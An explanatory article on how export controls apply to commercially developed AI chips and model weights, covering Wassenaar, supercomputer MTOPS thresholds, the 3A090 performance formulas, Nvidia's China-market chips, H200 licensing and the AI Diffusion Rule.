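# Export controls on technology developed for the commercial market: AI chips and AI models

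## What dual-use controls assume, and what changes when the market comes first

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from adversaries. The controls cover both arms and dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, computers and some chemicals. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and in January 2025 it issued a rule, since withdrawn, that would have also covered some AI models. Companies develop these chips and models for civilian customers, and armed forces adopt them later. But the legal powers used to control them descend from a 1940 law written for munitions and the machinery,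 tools and materials for making them.

### How a control works

A dual-use control combines a list of items, a list of destinations, checks on the buyer and the purpose, and a licence. In the United States, these controls are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An exporter first finds the item on the control list, where each entry has a technical description and a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The exporter then checks the code against the destination, because the EAR sort countries into groups and an item that needs a licence for one group may not need one for another. The exporter also checks the end user and the end use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for items that others in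 the same country can buy without one, and certain purposes, such as missile development, can trigger a licence requirement even for ordinary goods. If a licence is required and no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS, which approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions.

Two buyers in the same country can therefore get different licensing decisions on the same chip. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, case by case. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has deep ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does not benefit from that policy. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, as Baptista reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), and since 2019 BIS has had a policy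 of refusing most licences for it. Newer rules combine these elements more closely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. A separate restriction in the same rule, on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

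Arms on the US Munitions List fall under a different American regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 National Academies chapter, described a strict regime in which the State Department had to approve each transaction, foreign buyers needed written permission to resell, and no approvals went to actual or potential adversaries. The chapter called these controls relatively straightforward and dual-use controls more complex. The dual-use list at the time had 240 entries over 128 pages. Some entries were exact, such as the one for pulse modulators above 20 megawatts of peak power, while others were "basket" categories meant to cover new products that the list did not yet describe. Officials had to judge which commercial goods would add significantly to an adversary's military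 strength and allow the rest to be exported.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country's export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from one of that country's allies. In 1949 the United States and its partners set up the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body without a treaty. By 1987 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists for munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods to control exports to the Soviet bloc and China. The United States also controlled many other items on its own and claimed authority over the re-export of American goods from third countries. According to the National Academies chapter, the allies accepted this because the United States was then the only source of many advanced products, and because countries that relied on American aid and protection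 were reluctant to object.

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states and now has 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. Members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and each enforces them through its own law. They also make their own licensing decisions, whereas CoCom members could block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere, rather than to restrain a particular adversary as CoCom did. Its members include Russia, the successor state to CoCom's main target.

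### Spin-off and spin-on

For much of the Cold War, governments expected new technology to start in defence and spread to civilian uses. The atomic bomb had shown how fast basic research could become militarily decisive, so Washington kept funding early work with possible military uses, and civilian products followed. This movement from military to civilian use is called spin-off, and the movement of technology from civilian markets into military use is called spin-on. According to the National Academies chapter, the civil sector began to lead the military in many advanced fields during the years of détente around 1970, and controls therefore reached an ever-growing share of American commercial exports.

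By the early 1990s, an industrialist could treat the commercial sector's lead in many technologies as settled. In *Control of Dual-Use Technologies*, a contribution to a National Academies volume on export control after the Cold War, Rittenhouse (1994) sorted technologies by whether the commercial sector or defence led. The commercial sector led in solid-state devices, electronic components, computers, software, chemicals and biology. The two shared the lead in jet engines, satellites and nuclear technology. Defence alone led in stealth, submarines, reactive armour and cannon tubes. The explanation was scale, since an electronics maker has to spread its development costs over televisions, appliances, games and cars, and no defence ministry buys enough to support a separate line.

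Rittenhouse was a senior vice-president of General Electric, which sold to both the commercial and military markets, and the paper's advice suited such a company. It recommended controlling only the application of a technology in weapons, and no longer trying to control the underlying technology. This works only if turning a commercial product into a military one takes a distinct engineering step. Building a radar from commercial parts takes such a step, but putting an AI chip in a server to military use may not, because the same hardware can run a weapons simulation or a shop's recommendations with different software.

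How far AI chips were "commercially born" is open to argument. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit at the end of the 1950s, but its first large customers were the Minuteman II missile and Apollo guidance computer programmes. Civilian buyers took the larger share only towards the end of the 1960s. AI chips grew out of the graphics processors that Nvidia built for video games in the 1990s. Nvidia later made them programmable for general calculation and found that researchers were using them to train neural networks. But the Pentagon's research agency had paid for some of the earlier university work on computer graphics and chip design. For export control, these origins matter less than whose orders pay for the next generation of chips. In 1963 those orders came from missile and space programmes, so a government could shape integrated circuits as a customer.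 The orders that fund new AI chips come from cloud companies and AI developers.

### What China's armed forces have sought

Spin-on concerns export officials mainly because armed forces have a use for the commercial product as sold. The fullest public evidence for this comes from Chinese procurement notices. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study that John Costello, a former White House cyber official, did for the company, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a specific model of accelerator, a chip that speeds up AI calculations. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, more than any other model. Its successor, the H100, appears in 58.

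The buyers include every major branch of the PLA. In January 2024, one unit of its Cyberspace Force wanted servers with A100-class chips and required the servers to run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. Other units worked on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*.

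The records are better evidence of demand than of possession. WireScreen writes of "acquiring" chips, but the study also found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, so "sought" is the more careful verb, as in The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China's military does not rely on the company's chips. Procurement notices cannot settle that, because they don't show how much of the PLA's computing runs on Nvidia hardware. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, notes that the PLA kept buying Nvidia chips even as it used a growing share of processors from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The brief cites this as a sign that China lacks good substitutes, but reluctance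 to give up Nvidia's software would produce the same pattern.

Universities also use AI chips for purposes that a licensing officer who knows only the chip and the city cannot tell apart. Baptista found that Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Another of the university's institutes paid for computing on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, work that could serve an airliner or a missile. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, lists restricted hardware that Peking University's health science centre ordered for medical AI.

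### The premises of control

Controls on a submarine or a cannon tube depend on conditions that are usually taken for granted. The government is the main customer, so it knows who makes the item, and there are few makers. They lose little civilian business when the government refuses a foreign sale. Other countries able to supply the item will also refuse. The design changes slowly enough for a written description to stay accurate.

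Spin-on weakens the government's knowledge of the trade, though unevenly. In Rittenhouse's account, a pure defence company negotiated its research budget with the Pentagon, usually every year, while firms selling off-the-shelf products generally took no Pentagon research money, so officials had no contract through which to monitor them. With AI chips, officials know who the designers are but lose track of the resellers. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s from a little-known local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and Costello traced 374 firms connected to the PLA's purchases, some with a single employee. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reported that even among Nvidia's acknowledged partners, more than two dozen had sought to supply bodies affiliated with the PLA.

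The premise that there are few makers holds up best. Each generation of leading chips needs more expensive factories, and most producers have dropped out. A mass market usually draws in competitors instead, and in 1994 Rittenhouse thought the spread of enabling technologies was inevitable. TSMC in Taiwan now makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest features. Some weapons have more makers. This concentration gives governments a place to apply controls, and the US foreign direct product rule uses it by covering goods made abroad with controlled US technology or equipment. Huawei's processors show that the bottleneck is not complete.

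The biggest difference between controlling a commercial item and a military one is the loss of civilian sales. Only armed forces buy reactive armour, so refusing to export it loses no civilian sales. China is a large civilian market for chips, and Nvidia argues that staying out of it would hand market share to Huawei and help Chinese firms catch up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, adds that continued sales keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument could still be right. If civilian revenue pays for the next generation of chips, a lost sale can weaken the technical lead that the control is meant to protect. Members of Congress reply that the same chips speed up Chinese work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. Both effects can be real, and their relative size is hard to measure. The US government has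 moved towards selling, authorising exports of some higher-end chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

A control list describes specific technology, so it can become outdated as the technology changes. Rittenhouse noted that jet-engine technology is relatively long-lived, unlike computers and electronics. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. A company can also design a chip to fall just below a performance threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The A800 was legal to sell there for roughly twelve months and appears in 70 of Costello's records. But military demand changes more slowly than the market, so a rule that describes an older chip can still cover something a weapons laboratory wants. Chinese institutes were still paying for access to the A100 in 2026, six years after its release.

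### Agreement among suppliers

Updating the international lists is slower. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists require the consent of all 42 members, who hold one plenary a year, and adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Russia has used its veto to block updates since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members cannot expel Russia because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and creating one would require Russia's vote.

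Governments have instead begun to control the blocked items on their own. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Japan and others placed national controls on quantum computers, semiconductor technology or both. That September, BIS added a licence exception for 24 technologies, under which exporters do not need a licence if the destination has equivalent controls. CSIS saw this as the early form of a new regime, open to any country that writes matching rules.

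National lists work badly inside the European Union because goods move freely between member states. A machine controlled in one country can go to a neighbour and leave the Union from there. EU law offers a partial remedy. The European Commission publishes a compilation of national lists, most recently in July 2026, and a member state may, but need not, require a licence for an item on another's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

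In September 2025 the Commission went further and added the blocked items to the common EU list. EU law allows the Commission to amend the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, and Russia had prevented any such commitment at Wassenaar. So the member states each accepted the extra controls themselves, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), and informed the Commission on 23 May 2025. The new list took effect on 15 November, with the added items in a "500 series" of entries. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries a month later, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

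Wassenaar continues on a smaller scale. Its plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change on AI chips or models. The next plenary is in December 2026. Few governments want to abolish the body, since many countries, including non-members such as Taiwan and Singapore, base their own laws on its lists. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, found no significant effort to dismantle any of the existing instruments, even though states increasingly acted outside them.

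The veto does less damage for leading chips than it would for a widely made product, because a handful of governments can control most of the supply. Russia is not an important supplier, and Taiwan, which is, has never been a member. The EU is still extending its control list. A further update, in force since 20 November 2026, added more integrated circuits and equipment for EUV lithography to the 500 series, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the trade-software company AEB. Governments find it harder to agree about China than about which items to control. CSIS reported that European governments were wary of controls that named China as the target, because they feared harming trade and investment. Exporters must apply for a licence for items added to the EU list, but each member state still decides whether to grant it.

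## Drawing the line by performance: supercomputers and AI chips

The United States has usually set a speed above which computers and chips need an export license. Exporters can look up a product's speed but not its military value. But as commercial products get faster, a fixed threshold eventually covers office equipment. This happened with supercomputer controls in the 1990s, and the AI chip rules have had some of the same problems since 2022.

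### Supercomputers and MTOPS

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's design. The threshold in 1992 was 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a history written for Congress. Ordinary workstations soon exceeded it, and their makers lobbied for relief. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS, as Johnston (1998) described in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. Japan, the other main producer, objected and would accept only 1,500. The American threshold also stayed at 1,500 until January 1996.

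From 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer. In a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India, civilian customers could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military customers up to 2,000. The civilian limit rose to 12,300 in a revision announced in July 1999, to 20,000 in February 2000 and to 28,000 that August, when the separate military limit disappeared. These changes were partly a response to Intel's product plans. According to *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, officials chose the 1999 limit for military buyers by estimating how fast computers with four or eight Pentium processors would run in July 2000. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which put many office machines above the 1996 civilian limit.

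### The Stanford test

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study proposed that a workable threshold must lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of computers that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer with acceptable effort and expense. The upper bound is the performance that important military work requires. A threshold below the lower bound burdens trade without stopping determined buyers, and one above the upper bound leaves some computers capable of that military work uncontrolled. No threshold will work if the lower bound rises above the upper one.

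The lower limit depended on how easily a computer could be tracked, as well as on its speed. A computer is hard to track if it is small and cheap, if its owner can upgrade it without the maker's help, and if thousands of units are sold through resellers. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went. On this reasoning, machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, and those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American military programs ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. That left a narrow gap, and the government set its civilian limit at the bottom of it.

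GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the evidence for both limits and found no data behind the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The officials' own study used vague criteria. One was the number of units sold above which tracking becomes difficult, which the study put at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study classed everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable. Two years later Johnson told the Senate that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms used to justify each relaxation. Whether an item is controllable also depends on how much governments and companies spend on controlling it.

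Foreign competition had not made the computers available either. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. But American processors had spread abroad. The United States mostly left them uncontrolled, and buyers could assemble them into larger machines. Officials cited the resulting availability as a reason to relax the controls, although American policy had helped create it.

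Officials gave the upper limit less attention. An Energy Department study of how such computers could help foreign nuclear programmes appeared in June 1998, two and a half years after the relaxation. It found that China's programme stood to gain the most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president accepted that computers in the newly freed range could be used for work on aircraft design, radar and submarine detection, but he freed them anyway because they were so common. By then the Stanford group had also become more doubtful about controls. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding applications that were vital, within an adversary's abilities and dependent on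 a computer whose export governments could still control.

Clustering, which links many ordinary computers to work on one problem, undermined the MTOPS system the most. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, two and a half times the limit that Washington set the following year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control of individual machines ineffective and MTOPS an outdated measure. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. But the limit kept rising, to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, and in December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a different measure.

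### The 2022 rule and the chips built to pass it

When BIS turned to AI in October 2022, it controlled the processor itself, which the supercomputer rules had largely left uncontrolled. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *New chip export controls explained*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf described the rule's target as China's use of advanced computing and chipmaking to modernise its armed forces. The rule covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition addressed clustering, because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

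Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its link runs at 600 GB/s. The rule therefore covered the A100, which slightly exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second. For the A800, Nvidia kept the processing speed and cut the link to 400 GB/s. It then slowed the link on the much faster H100 and sold that version in China as the H800. Both sales were legal because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Good engineering could partly make up for the slower link. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

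### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry for AI chips. It dropped the link speed and defined two quantities:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Data sheets usually count both operations already, so a reader can find TPP by multiplying each advertised speed by its bit length and taking the highest result. The applicable area is the area of the logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors.

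For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule has two grades of control:

| Grade | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

If the rule limited only TPP, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and a buyer could connect them again. The density limits would still cover the small chips, because they would have the same density as the large one. To get under the density limits, a company has to spread modest performance over a lot of expensive silicon.

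BIS reviews licence applications for exports of higher-grade chips to China with a presumption of denial. Exporters can ship lower-grade chips there under a licence exception after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object. The rules are looser for gaming chips. The entry doesn't cover those with a TPP below 4,800, and exporters can use the notification procedure for faster ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, was above that limit, so the company made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

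The H20, Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, shows how closely a company can design to such a rule. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 line. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with most of the processing capacity disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. At that density, a TPP of 2,400 would have put it in the lower grade. Its TPP is above the 1,600 line, but that line applies only to chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 therefore needed no licence under the 2023 thresholds.

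| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's performance as measured by TPP, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip blocked, estimated that it performs 20% better than the H100 at inference, the running of a model after training. Inference often depends on how fast a chip can read the model from memory, which neither TPP nor density measures. MTOPS had the same weakness. It reduced several kinds of performance to one number, so designers could cut the kind it counted and keep the others.

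The Stanford test gives a mixed result for these thresholds. Leading AI chips are easier to control than the computers of 2000 because so few companies can make them. The upper limit is harder to find because some of the military work in China's procurement notices, such as password cracking, also runs on gaming cards. BIS aimed mainly at the training of large AI systems, which takes thousands of powerful chips. A threshold can slow that training even if it doesn't stop smaller military jobs.

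BIS also kept its thresholds fixed as the chips on the market improved. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, expected this to widen the gap between the chips legally available in China and those available elsewhere. In the 1990s, officials had treated a threshold that fell behind the market as a fault to correct. But a policy meant to preserve a lead works by letting the threshold fall behind, provided that China cannot make the restricted chips itself.

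### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which closed the gap in the 2023 measures. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

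President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now considers applications to sell to buyers in China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies; its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

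Several conditions protect American customers. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new designs made for China. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

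The government collects its 25% share through a tariff that is separate from the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Trump imposed the 25% tariff on imports of these chips, which come from Taiwan and enter the United States for testing before they go on to China.

Raising the MTOPS threshold had allowed newly exempt computers to be sold without government review. The 2026 rule still requires applications to BIS, so its effect depends largely on how BIS reviews them. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

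Few H200 chips have reached China since. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers had nevertheless received approval. As of August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 chips, though their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report that cites the Financial Times.

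By then the main obstacle was China's own import licensing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company has to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Chinese regulators suggested keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which has a separate customs system. American rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so the new American licensing policy applies there, whereas exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

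### Selling or denying

Nvidia's recent results weaken the argument that Chinese revenue funds American research. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier. Its forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As long as buyers elsewhere will take every chip Nvidia can make, a chip sold in China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when losing a market as large as China could reduce research budgets.

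The claim that sales hold back Chinese chipmakers has better support. China's government wants Nvidia's H200s kept off the mainland to help domestic producers, which suggests that it too expects them to take business from Huawei. James reported that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the country's market. Supporters of sales blame this on three years of export controls, but China had set out to replace foreign chips well before 2022, so Huawei would have had state support even without the controls.

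Those who favour denial reply that computing power is what China's AI developers lack most. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The licences for ByteDance and Tencent alone cover that many H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) compared the new policy with China's expected production and concluded that it gave Chinese companies considerably more room to plan. But output is growing. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If it did, imports on the scale of the two licences would matter less than a year earlier.

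The two sides differ most over whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. If Chinese companies would still buy every chip Huawei can make, each H200 adds computing power without harming Huawei. If they would buy Nvidia's chips instead, sales reduce the revenue and experience that Huawei needs to improve. Beijing's import licences make the first case more likely, because officials can admit enough H200s to relieve a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The deliveries of August 2026 fit that pattern. If they do limit imports this way, American sales can do little to slow Huawei, however many licences BIS grants. The sales known so far, about 20,000 chips, have not added much to China's computing power either.

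Denying chips can do harm that a count of chips doesn't measure. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls first presented as a narrow safeguard have spread across large parts of the chip and computing industries. Triolo works for a firm that advises companies on China, but the history of 3A090 supports part of his argument. Each chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rule led BIS to change what it measured, and by 2023 the thresholds covered a gaming card.

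The January 2026 policy may not last. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licences, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

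## When the controlled thing is software: model weights and access to a running model

Chip controls apply to physical goods that have to be shipped. A trained AI model is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Its owner can sell the model's services worldwide without sending the file anywhere. A government can restrict the file or access to the running model. The United States put some weights on its control list in January 2025 but never enforced the rule. In June 2026, it restricted access to two running models for 18 days.

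### What counts as an export

Under the EAR, emailing controlled software to someone abroad is an export, just as mailing a disk is. Model weights are easy to send. The 405 billion weights in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. A company also exports controlled weights when it copies them to a data centre in another country, perhaps to serve customers there faster.

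An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the EAR treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which lawyers call a deemed export. A chip designer in California may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can read a design file. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

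Someone who uses a program over the internet gets its results but no copy of it. BIS considered such cases in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on BIS's website, and the cloud industry relies on them.

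### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s the United States tried to control another kind of commercial software. The government listed encryption as a munition because it had long been a military and diplomatic technology, but by the middle of the decade web browsers and online shops needed it too. Companies could export it easily only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find a key from Netscape's export browser in eight days. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

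The rules covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore printed its code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them in 1997. The computer scientist Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restricting source code in this way violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Foreign competition was the software industry's best argument against the controls. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

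Closed weights, which a developer keeps private, are harder for a foreign company to replace than encryption software was. A few good programmers could build an encryption product from methods published in academic journals. Much of the design of AI models is public too, but producing the weights takes a training run on thousands of advanced chips. A ban on exporting weights also costs an AI company little in lost sales, because it can answer foreign customers from its own servers, whereas a browser company had to give each foreign customer a copy of its encryption. A ban on foreign access, however, costs the AI company all its foreign revenue from the model.

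The comparison is much closer for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once PGP was on computers in Europe, no licence requirement could remove it, and a published model is just as hard to recall. The same is true of a stolen copy of a closed model, so a control on closed weights also depends on how well developers guard them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

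The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control-list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate the operations in a training run is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

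6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

One of the largest models with public training details was therefore at a little over a third of the threshold. It would have been exempt anyway, because BIS left out open-weight models, judging that the benefits of publishing them still outweighed the risks. BIS also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in controlling a model when a better one is free to download.

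Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. Under an exception, companies based in the United States or a close ally could keep weights in data centres abroad if the sites met security conditions, though not in countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule also sorted countries into three groups for chip sales. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy almost freely, and the restrictions on China and other embargoed countries stayed in place. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members. BIS capped each country in this middle group at about 790 million TPP through 2027. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

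790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The cap therefore equalled about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies could exceed it if BIS approved their data centres.

BIS reasoned that each leading model stored abroad added to the risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country with good controls of its own. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. But BIS also wanted people abroad to benefit from American AI, and it accepted that developers might need to store models overseas to serve approved foreign customers well. BIS aimed to keep the weights and the largest training clusters in safe places while still letting people abroad use the models.

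Most objections concerned the chips. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and so did most of the semiconductor industry. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted stronger chip controls, The Washington Times (2025) noted. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. China had few AI chips to spare in 2025, so the immediate danger was small, but governments plan data centres years ahead and may avoid a supplier that limits how many chips they can buy. The European Commission protested that all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. A cap on Poland but not on Germany would have divided the EU's single market.

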